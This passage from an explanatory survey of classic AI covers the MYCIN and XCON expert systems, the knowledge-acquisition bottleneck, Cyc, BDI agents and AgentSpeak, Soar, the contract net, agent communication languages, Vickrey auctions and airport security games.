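MYCIN and the best Stanford specialist differed by only two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases, so it is reasonable to conclude that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. That is still impressive, especially because it didn't prescribe every possible drug to be safe. The hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

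All the scores were low. For one case, four of the evaluators chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rated that choice unacceptable.

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, and the team never carried out its planned ward trial. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's final chapter, gives several reasons. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. The program needed an expensive type of computer that hospitals didn't have. It covered only a few types of infection, and the doctors at Stanford's teaching hospital didn't particularly want help with them. The developers had assumed that good advice on a real problem would be enough to get doctors to use the program, and wrote, "In retrospect, that was naive." A later medical review, *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*,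 also cites ethical concerns.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had a more routine problem and got much more use out of its expert system. Digital built its VAX computers to order, so somebody had to check that each order included compatible parts and the right cables, and work out how everything fitted into the cabinets. After failing to write a conventional program for this, the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote R1, later known as XCON. XCON chained forwards from the customer's order, adding to the specification step by step until it was complete.

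By 1986 R1/XCon had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University. Digital later claimed savings of about $40 million. Any estimate of savings depends on a guess about how many mistakes people would have made without the program, so the order count is more reliable.

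XCON was expensive to maintain because new products needed new rules. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Kent Jensen wrote that it had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them would change every year. Adding a rule to such a system can affect when the old ones apply, even though rules are in theory pieces of knowledge that people can add or remove independently. Digital eventually had to rewrite the system with more structure.

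The MYCIN team had foreseen this on a much smaller scale. In 1976, one member was writing meningitis rules with certainty factors as low as 0.05, so that several rules had to apply before a conclusion passed the 0.2 threshold. In emails reproduced in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, his colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging the system's performance.

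### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

*Major Lessons from This Work* calls knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Experts often can't state the rules they follow, and the more complicated the subject, the less time they have to spare. The MYCIN team found it much easier to correct a rule after seeing it go wrong on a particular patient, so they had to build the knowledge base by trial and error. Experts also disagree, and the team's best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Attempts to let doctors enter rules without an engineer mostly failed.

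MYCIN's rules were also hard to reuse. "If A, then B" looks the same whether it records a definition, a cause, a statistical correlation or a rule of thumb. When the team built a teaching program on the same knowledge base, students couldn't make much sense of the rules because the knowledge base left out the reasons behind them and the overall strategy of diagnosis.

CommonKADS, a method that came out of European research projects in the 1980s and 1990s, tackles this by separating three kinds of knowledge. For a car that won't start, they might look like this:

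| Kind of knowledge | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The subject itself | A flat battery stops the car from starting and the headlights from working |
| Inference | Basic steps of reasoning | Go from a complaint to its possible causes; compare an expected finding with the actual one |
| Task | The goal and the order of the steps | List the causes, choose one, test it, and repeat until the tests confirm one |

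An engineer who moves on to diagnosing broken boilers can keep the second and third rows and replace only the first. CommonKADS provides templates for common tasks, such as diagnosis, assessment and planning. These would have helped users of EMYCIN, which suited diagnosis but not planning. However, the method requires a lot of analysis before anything runs, whereas MYCIN's doctors stayed interested because Shortliffe could quickly show them what their latest rules did. Somebody also still has to get the fact about the battery from a mechanic, because no template supplies it.

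Ontology engineers can decide what to include by writing *competency questions* that the finished ontology must be able to answer. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox proposed this method in 1995. For a medical ontology, one question might be "Which disorders affect part of the heart?" If the reasoner's answer leaves out pericarditis, a statement in the ontology is missing or wrong. Engineers can also use the questions to decide when to stop, since they can leave out any fact that doesn't help answer one. However, the questions cover only what the engineers thought to ask, so they can miss other errors.

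### Cyc and Wikidata

Cyc was an attempt to overcome the bottleneck by entering everyday facts by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 because he thought that expert systems needed common sense. In a 2025 essay, Yuxi Liu estimated that Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to reach 30 million statements and rules, or nearly $7 each.

People disagree about whether this was worth it. Lenat maintained that Cyc could carry out long chains of reasoning and show every step, and his company, Cycorp, found paying customers. But Cyc has had few public tests. In one, Project Halo in the early 2000s, three teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, at around $10,000 a page, and ran their systems on exam questions. Cycorp's system came last. School chemistry doesn't need much common sense, so this wasn't an ideal test of Cyc's main strength. Still, after four decades,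 Cyc's supporters should have better public evidence than they do.

*Knowledge graphs* are less ambitious. They store facts mostly as links between things, such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw". MYCIN stored its facts about a patient in nearly the same form. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers and their programs have been building since 2012, had more than 115 million items and over 1.6 billion statements by 2025. Contributors don't need to understand the whole graph to add a birthplace and cite a source for it. If sources disagree, Wikidata can keep both answers. But a collection of simple facts supports much less reasoning than a set of rules, so it is little help in predicting, for example, what happens when someone tips a tray of cups.

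### Why the market collapsed

In the 1980s, some companies sold expert system shells, and others sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language researchers used for MYCIN and many similar programs. Both businesses were in serious trouble by the end of the decade.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen blame the decline of expert systems on difficulties with representing and acquiring knowledge, which fits what happened with MYCIN and XCON. A second explanation is that the market for specialized Lisp machines collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough to run Lisp at a much lower price. This explains the timing well, but cheaper computers should have helped the companies that sold expert system shells. Software Memories' *AI memories* names Teknowledge, Intellicorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group as the four leading shell vendors, and says that the vendors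 as a whole "didn't accomplish much". High maintenance costs, and sales promises that the systems could meet in only a few subjects, probably explain the vendors' troubles better.

A third view is that expert systems succeeded but people stopped calling them that. Software Memories lists successful uses including credit decisions at American Express and scheduling and aircraft maintenance at airlines. Banks and insurers still run large sets of hand-written rules, usually called "business rules". This view is clearly partly right, though it doesn't explain why the vendors did so badly.

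Publication counts can't settle whether expert systems have declined. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) analysed 257,000 papers and classed expert systems as a declining theme in every period from 1990 to 2022. But it included only papers that mention artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning or data science in the title or abstract. A paper on an insurer's business rules could easily use none of those terms and be left out.

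### Drafting knowledge with language models

The MYCIN team considered letting a program collect rules from medical journals but gave up because their software could process only simplified text, and simplifying an article took as much thought as writing the rules directly. Language models have removed that obstacle. In 2025, researchers built GPTKB v1.5 by extracting about 100 million facts from the language model GPT-4.1 for roughly $14,000. These simple facts are not equivalent to Cyc's rules, however, and any errors in the model's output end up in the collection.

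Extracting facts from a given text is safer, because people can compare the result with the original, but programs may leave some out. Belinda Mo and colleagues measured how many facts were kept in *KGGen* (2025), using 100 articles and 15 facts from each. Their language model system's graphs preserved about two-thirds of the facts. Microsoft's GraphRAG preserved just under half, and an older extraction program about 30%.

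Ontologies need more design than lists of facts do. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues had language models draft ontologies from 100 competency questions and 29 short descriptions of what users wanted. The best combination of model and prompt produced better drafts than novice engineers did, but some mistakes recurred and quality varied between drafts. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors.

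If a language model drafts 10,000 rules and 2% are wrong, a reviewer who doesn't know which 200 are wrong has to check all 10,000. Consistency checks and competency questions catch some of the errors, but a false rule can pass both. People also have to choose the competency questions and update the rules when products or treatments change. Where the experts are split four to four over penicillin, someone has to decide which rule to include.

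## Intelligent agents

MYCIN gave advice only when a doctor started a consultation, and it relied on the doctor to describe the patient and carry out the treatment. An agent, by contrast, gets information directly from its environment and acts in that environment itself. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) remark that AI researchers paid surprisingly little attention to building such systems until the mid to late 1980s. Many researchers have since adopted the definition of an agent in their survey, *Intelligent agents*.

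Under this definition, an agent has four properties. *Autonomy* means that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. *Reactivity* means that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes. *Pro-activeness* means that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals instead of only responding. *Social ability* means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.

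Learning is not on the list. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge writes that learning is vital for some applications and undesirable for others. For example, an engineer who has spent months testing a control system may well want it to keep behaving as it did in the tests.

### Thermostats, search engines and chess programs

A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off without human help, so it is autonomous and reacts to its environment, but it doesn't take the initiative or communicate. Wooldridge counts it as an agent but reserves the term *intelligent agent* for autonomous systems that react to their environment, take the initiative and communicate.

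In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed testing whether a system is an agent by checking whether its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat passes because the heating changes the temperature it measures next, while a payroll program fails. A search engine is harder to classify. The part that answers queries fails because it turns text into a list of links and then stops. The crawler, which follows links to find new pages and decides when to revisit old ones, has a better claim to being an agent. In Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy, every agent is reactive, autonomous, goal-directed and continuously running, while learning, communication and mobility are optional features that distinguish some kinds of agent.

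A chess program pursues a goal and responds to its opponent, though somebody has to start the game and the program communicates only through its moves. It can fairly be called an agent, but its environment is easy because it can see the whole board, every move has one certain effect, and the position does not change while the program chooses its next move.

Wooldridge points out that goal-directed behaviour is easy to program when a procedure's assumptions stay true until it finishes, because any ordinary procedure will then achieve its author's goal. Building a system that only reacts is also easy. Combining the two is difficult, because the agent must pursue a goal long enough to achieve it but detect when its plan no longer makes sense.

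Another way to decide whether a system is an agent is to look at how people explain its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. By this criterion alone, almost anything would count as an agent. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that one can consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is useless because everyone already has a simpler one. For a chess program, however, assuming that it wants to keep its queen is often a better way to predict its next move than reading its code. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore suggest that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms like "belief" and "desire". The drawback is that the answer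 depends on who is describing the system, since a programmer who knows the code well may not need those terms.

### Five kinds of agent

Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts agents by how they choose their actions. Botti (2025) summarises the five types in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. For a delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Type | How it chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies rules to what it senses now | Stops if something is in front of it |
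| Model-based | Also keeps track of what it can't currently sense | Avoids a road that it found closed an hour ago |
| Goal-based | Looks for actions that lead to a goal | Plans a route to the customer |
| Utility-based | Compares how good the possible outcomes are | Takes a slower road to protect a fragile package |
| Learning | Improves its choices through experience | Corrects its estimates of driving times after each trip |

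Only the learning agent has to learn. A programmer can supply everything the other four need, including the rules, the map and the value of an undamaged package. Learning can be added to any of those four designs, although the table makes it look like the highest level. For example, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is a simple reflex agent, even though it learned its behaviour from data.

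### Subsumption

In the 1980s, engineers usually built a mobile robot's control system as a chain. One part interpreted the sensor readings, the next updated a model of the world, and others made a plan and carried it out. The robot could do nothing until all the parts existed, and changing one could force changes to its neighbours. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching things, layer 1 makes it wander around, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Each layer, together with those below it, produces a complete working robot. Engineers debug each layer thoroughly before adding the next, and they never alter it afterwards.

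Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers can take over the role of lower ones. Layer 0 treats each point the sonar detects as repelling the robot with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Layer 1 reads these forces, combines them with its own heading, and replaces layer 0's steering command with the result. Layer 0 keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if layer 1 fails to produce a command in time.

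Brooks argued against internal models because they are difficult to maintain and soon become wrong. Sensors are noisy and the world keeps changing, so a robot's stored description may be inaccurate or out of date. The robot can often avoid this problem by sensing the world again, which led Brooks to write that the world is its own best model.

Wooldridge illustrates how far this can go with a design by Luc Steels for robots that collect rock samples on a distant planet. The samples lie in clusters, nobody has a map, and hills block communication between the robots. A radio signal from the mother ship gets stronger as a robot approaches, and each robot carries radioactive crumbs that other robots can detect. Six rules are enough, and a robot always follows the first one that applies:

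1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the ship, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, drop two crumbs and head towards the ship.
4. If there is a sample here, pick it up.
5. If there are crumbs here, pick up one and head away from the ship.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

A robot that finds samples leaves a trail on its way back, and other robots follow the trail out to the same cluster. Each robot removes some crumbs on the way out and drops twice as many if it returns with a sample. When the samples run out, the robots only remove crumbs, and the trail disappears. The ground stores what a map would otherwise have to record, and it even deletes old entries. Steels found that this worked nearly as well as possible in many situations. (The rules simplify Brooks's design, in which higher layers can override lower ones. Here the most basic rule always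 wins.)

The approach works well if everything a robot needs to know is within reach of its sensors, but a delivery robot that can't see a closed road five kilometres away will drive all the way there. Wooldridge adds that agents without models inevitably take a short-term view, and that it is hard to see how they could learn from experience. Designing one takes trial and error, because its overall behaviour comes from interactions between layers, and these become too complicated to understand when there are more than about ten layers.

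Brooks's position was less extreme than his slogans. The 1986 paper calls map making "of crucial importance" and lists building maps, planning routes and reasoning about objects among its future layers. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later protest that he had never ruled out all representation, only the traditional kind, and that a robot could have "partial models of the world". He also thought that AI research should be based on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni disagreed in *Intelligence without Robots*, arguing that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them take much less money and effort.

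Many designers compromised by putting a planning layer above a reactive one. They then had to decide which layer would control the robot. If three layers connect directly to the motors and each can suggest ten actions, a designer may have to consider $10^3 = 1{,}000$ combinations. Passing control only between neighbouring layers reduces this to at most $2 \times 10^2 = 200$, but then a fault in any layer can stop the whole agent.

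### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention and starts with how people commit themselves to plans. In a standard account of rational choice, an agent considers all available actions and takes the one with the highest expected value. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) objected that real agents need time for this calculation, and that the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change and make the result worthless.

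Intentions reduce the amount of calculation an agent has to do. Suppose a robot could deliver a package or recharge its battery, and it commits to the delivery. According to Wooldridge's account of Bratman's theory, that intention has four effects. The robot looks for a way to carry it out, and tries another if the first fails. It ignores options that conflict with the delivery, such as spending the afternoon at the charging station. It keeps the intention until it has delivered the package, finds that it can't, or no longer has a reason to. It can also make other plans that assume the package will arrive.

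In a program, beliefs, desires and intentions are data structures. The beliefs are usually a list of facts, the desires are goals the agent could pursue, and the intentions are the goals it has committed to, together with partly completed plans for achieving them. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed in the 1980s, was among the first of this kind. In 1996, Anand Rao reduced its main ideas to a small programming language, AgentSpeak.

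An AgentSpeak programmer writes a library of plans. As Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) explain in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, a plan has a *trigger*, the event that makes it relevant; a *context*, the conditions under which the agent may use it; and a *body*, which lists actions and subgoals. These four plans are for a robot that is at town B with a package for C, and can drive there directly or through D:

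```
+!deliver(P) : true               <- !reach(c); unload(P).
+!reach(c)   : at(b) & open(b,c)  <- drive(b,c).
+!reach(c)   : at(b) & open(b,d)  <- drive(b,d); drive(d,c).
-!reach(c)   : at(b) & open(b,d)  <- !reach(c).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context after it, and the body after the arrow. `+!` marks a new goal and `-!` a goal that has failed.

An interpreter runs the agent in a loop. It updates the beliefs from the sensors and records any changes as events. It picks one event, finds the plans whose trigger matches, and discards those whose context is false. It adds one of the remaining plans to the agent's intentions, then picks an intention and carries out its next step. Each intention is a stack, with the plan for the current subgoal on top of the plan that needs it.

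Suppose all roads are open when the robot receives its order, but somebody then closes the road from B to C.

| Step | What happens | Intention afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal `deliver` arrives, and one plan matches | Deliver |
| 2 | The plan's first step is the subgoal `reach(c)`. Both routes are possible, and the interpreter takes the first | Direct route, on top of deliver |
| 3 | The robot finds a barrier at the start of the road. The action `drive(b,c)` fails, and the interpreter removes `open(b,c)` from the beliefs | Direct route has failed; deliver remains |
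| 4 | The failure triggers the fourth plan. The robot is still at B and the road to D is open, so the plan sets the goal `reach(c)` again | Retry, on top of deliver |
| 5 | The context of the direct route is now false, which leaves the route through D | Detour, on top of retry and deliver |
| 6 | The robot drives through D to C and unloads | None |

The robot gave up its route but kept its intention to deliver. If the road to D had also been closed, the fourth plan would not have applied. The failure would then have passed down to `deliver`, and with no plan to handle it, the interpreter would have dropped the whole intention. The robot also had to record the closure, because if `open(b,c)` had stayed among its beliefs, it would have kept trying the same road.

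Choosing a stored plan is quick, but the robot has only the plans that somebody wrote. If a third route runs through town E and the library doesn't include it, the robot gives up, whereas a classical planner with a map of the roads would find the route.

Bordini and colleagues identify another weakness in standard BDI languages. If a radio message about the closure arrives while the robot is already on the road, a plan for reacting to it would run as a separate intention, and the program wouldn't record that it is related to the delivery. They let programmers put such reactions inside the plan for the relevant goal, so that the reactions apply only while the agent is pursuing that goal. They added this feature to Jason and ASTRA, two programming platforms based on AgentSpeak.

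Researchers have also questioned the basic design. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists and planning researchers asked whether an agent needs all three of beliefs, desires and intentions, while sociologists and some researchers on groups of agents thought three were too few. The case for storing intentions separately rests on Bratman's testable claim that an agent gains more from the deliberation that commitment avoids than it loses in missed opportunities.

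### How often to reconsider

Tileworld is a simulated grid where an agent scores points by taking tiles to holes while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider constantly. They varied how fast the world changed.

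Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. In rapidly changing worlds, cautious agents tended to do better because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and took advantage of new opportunities.

Martha Pollack, one of Tileworld's creators, extended these experiments in a more complicated version where agents also had to manage fuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports her tests of 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was widest at intermediate rates. It was not statistically significant at the slowest setting, where there was usually enough time for extra deliberation, or at the fastest,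 where both agents failed at nearly everything.

So Pollack confirmed that commitment can help, but didn't find the advantage for cautious agents in fast-changing worlds. The two studies used different versions of Tileworld and different rules for when to reconsider, and the best policy presumably depends on how long reconsidering takes. If it took no time, an agent could do it constantly. Both results also come from a deliberately artificial world, so they are better evidence that the right degree of commitment varies than of how committed a real robot should be.

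Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would lead to a different decision, but it can't determine that without reconsidering. Designers therefore rely on signals that take little computation to check. The delivery robot above is a rather bold agent because it reconsiders its route only when a drive fails, so it would never detect that a faster road had opened.

### BDI systems in use

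Some of the best-known applications are old. Wooldridge mentions PRS systems for managing air traffic at Sydney airport and for diagnosing faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system, which fires small thrusters to steer it. Both tasks suit BDI because they have established procedures to put in the plan library, and conditions can change during a procedure.

Researchers have brought AgentSpeak to mainstream languages and web systems. In *Implementing Agents in JavaScript*, Kampik (2025) lists versions for Java and Kotlin but concedes that professional programmers still find agent programming hard to adopt, partly because AgentSpeak requires them to learn logic programming as well. His own library, JS-son, lets them write beliefs as ordinary JavaScript objects and plans as ordinary functions. A plan can call a language model for a step such as drafting a letter. Using ordinary JavaScript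 seems sensible, because a programmer who wants an agent to keep its commitments and recover from failures shouldn't need to learn an unfamiliar style of programming first.

### Soar

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of intelligent behaviour. It is often also meant as a theory of the human mind. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, one of the best known cognitive architectures, in the early 1980s, and Laird's group has continued to develop it.

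Soar has a working memory that describes the current situation and a long-term memory of if-then rules. In each cycle, all matching rules apply at the same time. Some propose *operators*, which are possible next steps such as taking a particular road, and others add preferences between them. Soar then selects one operator, and further rules carry it out. Soar makes a new choice at every step, using whatever rules are relevant, whereas an AgentSpeak programmer packages a course of action as a plan.

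If the rules propose both the direct road and the detour but don't rank them, Soar reaches an *impasse*. It then creates a *substate*, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. There it might simulate both routes, find that the direct one is shorter, and return a preference for it. Impasses can also arise within substates, so Soar can deliberate as deeply as a problem requires, but it does so only when its rules don't determine what to do next.

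Soar has several learning mechanisms. The oldest is *chunking*. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces which facts about the original situation the result depended on and stores a new rule that links those facts directly to the result. The next time the robot is at B with a package for C and both roads are open, the new rule makes Soar choose the direct road immediately, without an impasse. Like clause learning in a SAT solver, chunking saves the result of reasoning that the program could have repeated. It mainly makes Soar faster, and if the simulation in the substate was wrong, the new rule will be wrong too.

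Later versions of Soar added reinforcement learning, which is machine learning in the usual sense and adjusts numerical preferences between operators. If the direct road usually turns out to be jammed, Soar can learn to prefer the detour even without a rule about traffic. Soar can also store facts in a semantic memory and records of past situations in an episodic memory. If a programmer switches these mechanisms off, Soar can still choose operators and work through impasses using its existing rules.

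## Multi-agent systems

A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents that share an environment and must coordinate, negotiate or compete. If ten delivery robots share the roads, the best action for each depends on what the other nine do. The robots may also have different information or work for owners with different interests.

AAAI traces the field to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when research on building complete agents came together with research on making several AI programs solve a problem jointly. Researchers expected people to hand tasks to software agents. Because people's goals can conflict, the agents would need to negotiate as well as reason.

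### The contract net

Cooperation is easier to organise if all the agents have the same owner, but they still need a way to divide the work, and there may be no central computer that knows what each of them can do. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) bases a solution on the way businesses put work out to tender. Its example is a network of computers, called nodes, that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. A node that needs work done becomes the *manager* of that task, and a node that takes it on becomes a *contractor*.

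| Message | From | Contents in the traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Task announcement | Manager | The kind of task and the manager's position; who may bid (nodes in area A with a sensor); what a bid must include; a deadline |
| Bid | Possible contractor | Its position, and the name and type of each of its sensors |
| Award | Manager | Which of those sensors to use |
| Report | Contractor | Partial results along the way, or the final result |
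| Termination | Manager | An order to stop work, which also ends any subcontracts |

A sensor node compares the announcements it receives and bids to the nearest manager, since communication is more reliable over short distances. The manager picks a group of bidders that covers its area with a good mix of sensors. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too. No single node's failure can block the whole process, and if a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again.

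If no node bids, the manager can ask for immediate replies to find out why. Nodes then answer that they are busy, that they are ineligible or that they ranked the task too low. If all are busy, the manager can wait and try again. If all are ineligible, repeating the announcement is pointless, and the manager may have to relax the eligibility conditions. When the whole network is busy, task announcements mostly waste capacity, so the protocol also lets idle nodes announce that they are available.

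Smith accepted some inefficiency to keep the number of messages down. Bids are binding, and a node can have several outstanding, so it may win several contracts at once and have to queue them. Letting nodes refuse contracts would add at least one message to every award.

The protocol suits problems that split into fairly independent parts. Designers still have to decide what the messages contain for each application. The protocol also relies on honest bids, because a node that exaggerated its abilities could win work that another node would do better. Nodes with the same owner have no reason to exaggerate.

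### Agent communication languages

Smith's nodes shared a simple language that their designers had agreed on. Agents from different developers need a more general one. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a project that the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. It draws on *speech act theory*, which treats speaking as a kind of action. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a football referee, who makes something a foul by saying "foul", while a player who says the same word doesn't change the state of the game.

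KQML therefore separates the type of act from its content. A robot that needs to find a package might send this message:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      robot-1
  :receiver    depot
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    deliveries
  :content     (location package-7 ?town))
```

The word `ask-one` marks the message as a question that needs one answer. The content can be in any language, and the ontology field identifies the vocabulary it uses. A program that only forwards messages can ignore the content. The depot would reply with a `tell` message containing the town and the label `q1`, so the robot can match the answer to its question.

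The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body with many telecoms companies among its members, developed a similar language called FIPA-ACL. Its messages look almost the same as KQML's, but it came with formal definitions in terms of beliefs and intentions, the concepts behind BDI agents. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, reproduce the condition under which agent $i$ may inform agent $j$ of a statement $\varphi$:

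$$B_i\,\varphi \;\land\; \lnot B_i\,(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi)$$

$B_i\,\varphi$ means $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\,\varphi$ means $j$ has a definite belief about whether $\varphi$ is true, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\,\varphi$ means $j$ leans one way but is unsure. So the sender must believe the statement, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. This rule is stricter than those of ordinary conversation. For example, an agent that repeats an agreed price to close a deal breaks the rule, because it believes the other side already knows the price.

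The main objection to defining messages by an agent's beliefs and intentions is that nobody can check whether the agent has them. Suppose another company's robot informs yours that a road is open, and the road turns out to be closed. You can't tell whether the other robot's program was wrong or dishonest, or whether it contains anything that corresponds to a belief. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued that such definitions therefore don't suit independently built agents. Even Bordini (2011), who works on BDI programming languages, accepts that there is in general no way to attribute such mental states to agents.

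Labrou and colleagues considered the problem unsolved and expected many programmers to rely on their intuitive understanding of each message type instead of the formal definition. They also found that different versions of KQML generally couldn't work together, mainly because research groups had little reason to make them compatible. FIPA (2002) nevertheless made its library of message types a standard that December.

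Singh's alternative defines messages by the public commitments they create. A seller's offer commits the seller to supplying the goods if the buyer accepts, and acceptance commits the buyer to paying. Anyone with a record of the messages can work out who owes what without knowing how the agents are built. Chopra and colleagues now call the FIPA approach "long outdated", though they are promoting their own tools as a replacement.

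Those tools can find mistakes in a protocol before anyone has written an agent. In one example, a buyer requests an item, and then the seller may ship it and the buyer may pay for it, in either order. Each message lists the information it needs and the information it adds. In a faulty version, both the shipment and the payment fill in the field "paid", and the checking program reports that the buyer and seller could fill it in at the same time, possibly with different values.

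Public commitments seem clearly better for trade between strangers, where it matters who has broken a promise. They help less with statements of fact, because a record of messages doesn't show whether a claim such as "the road is open" was true. Developers now writing protocols for language model agents face the same problem.

### Auctions and mechanism design

An agent's costs are as private as its beliefs, but lying about costs can be made unprofitable. Suppose three robots with different owners can do a job, at costs of 4, 7 and 9. The customer wants to hire the robot with the lowest cost but doesn't know the costs. If the customer pays the lowest bidder the amount it bid, a robot that bids its true cost can never earn a profit. The robot with a cost of 4 should therefore bid just under the next-lowest bid, which it has to guess. If it guesses too high and bids 8, the robot with a cost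 of 7 can win the job by bidding 7.50, even though its cost is higher.

*Mechanism design* is the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to produce the result the designer wants. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed one such rule, in which a customer gives a job to the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid. If three robots bid their true costs and the two lowest are 4 and 7, the robot with a cost of 4 wins, receives 7 and makes a profit of 3.

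To see why honesty is best, take any one robot with cost $c$, and let $m$ be the lowest bid among the others. If it bids $b$, its profit is

$$\begin{cases} m - c & \text{if } b < m \\ 0 & \text{if } b > m \end{cases}$$

The bid determines only whether the robot wins, not how much it receives. Winning is profitable exactly when $m > c$, which is also when a bid of $c$ wins. A lower bid changes the result only if $b < m < c$, when the robot wins a job that costs more than it pays. A higher bid changes the result only if $c < m < b$, when the robot loses a profitable job. For example, if the robot with a cost of 7 bids 3, it receives 4 and loses 3. If the robot with a cost of 4 bids 6, it still receives 7, but if it bids 8, it gets nothing.

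Honest bidding is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do. Each robot can bid without guessing the others' costs, and the customer doesn't need to check that the bids are honest.

The customer pays 7 for a job that costs the robot 4, but paying winners their own bids would not necessarily save money, because the cheapest robot would then bid above its cost to try to get nearly 7. Under standard assumptions about how costs vary, the customer pays the same on average under either rule.

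A more serious weakness is that the proof covers only one robot acting alone. If the robots with costs of 4 and 7 have the same owner, the owner can withdraw the more expensive one and raise the payment from 7 to 9. Auctions for many jobs at once are harder. The usual extension of Vickrey's rule pays each robot the amount by which the others' total costs would rise if it weren't there. For a single job this gives 7 again, because without the cheapest robot another one would spend 7. To apply the rule, the customer must find the cheapest way to divide up the jobs. If the jobs are deliveries, this is NP-hard, and an approximate solution can make lying profitable again.

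AAAI notes that planning was at first the main influence on the theory of multi-agent systems, but game theory had replaced it by the early 2000s. Game theory is the study of how self-interested agents interact. Economists developed it for people and organisations, but it applies equally well to programs.

### Security games

Honest bids don't help when one side wants to harm the other. Suppose one guard protects an airport terminal, worth 3 to an attacker, and a car park, worth 1. An attacker who meets the guard gets nothing. The attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often the guard is in each place, but not where the guard will be on the day of the attack.

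If the guard is at the terminal with probability $p$, the attacker expects $3(1-p)$ from attacking the terminal and $p$ from attacking the car park.

| Guard's time at the terminal | Attack on terminal | Attack on car park | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best choice makes the two attacks equally attractive, so $3(1-p) = p$, which gives $p = 3/4$. If the guard spent any more time at the terminal, the attacker would do better at the car park, and if the guard spent any less, the attacker would do better at the terminal. Guarding the two places with equal probability is worse than never leaving the terminal, so the probabilities need to reflect what each target is worth.

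Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this idea, called ARMOR, in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how it schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. The program treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The police don't know which of several types of attacker they face, such as smugglers or well-funded terrorists. The program also takes into account that a checkpoint is less likely to catch someone in heavy traffic and that a captured attacker may gain something from publicity.

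Solving such games is NP-hard in general. In the largest game for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible deployments. ARMOR's solver handled four types of attacker within 80 seconds, while an older method couldn't handle more than two within 20 minutes. The police can require or forbid a particular checkpoint, and the program warns them if doing so undermines the schedule.

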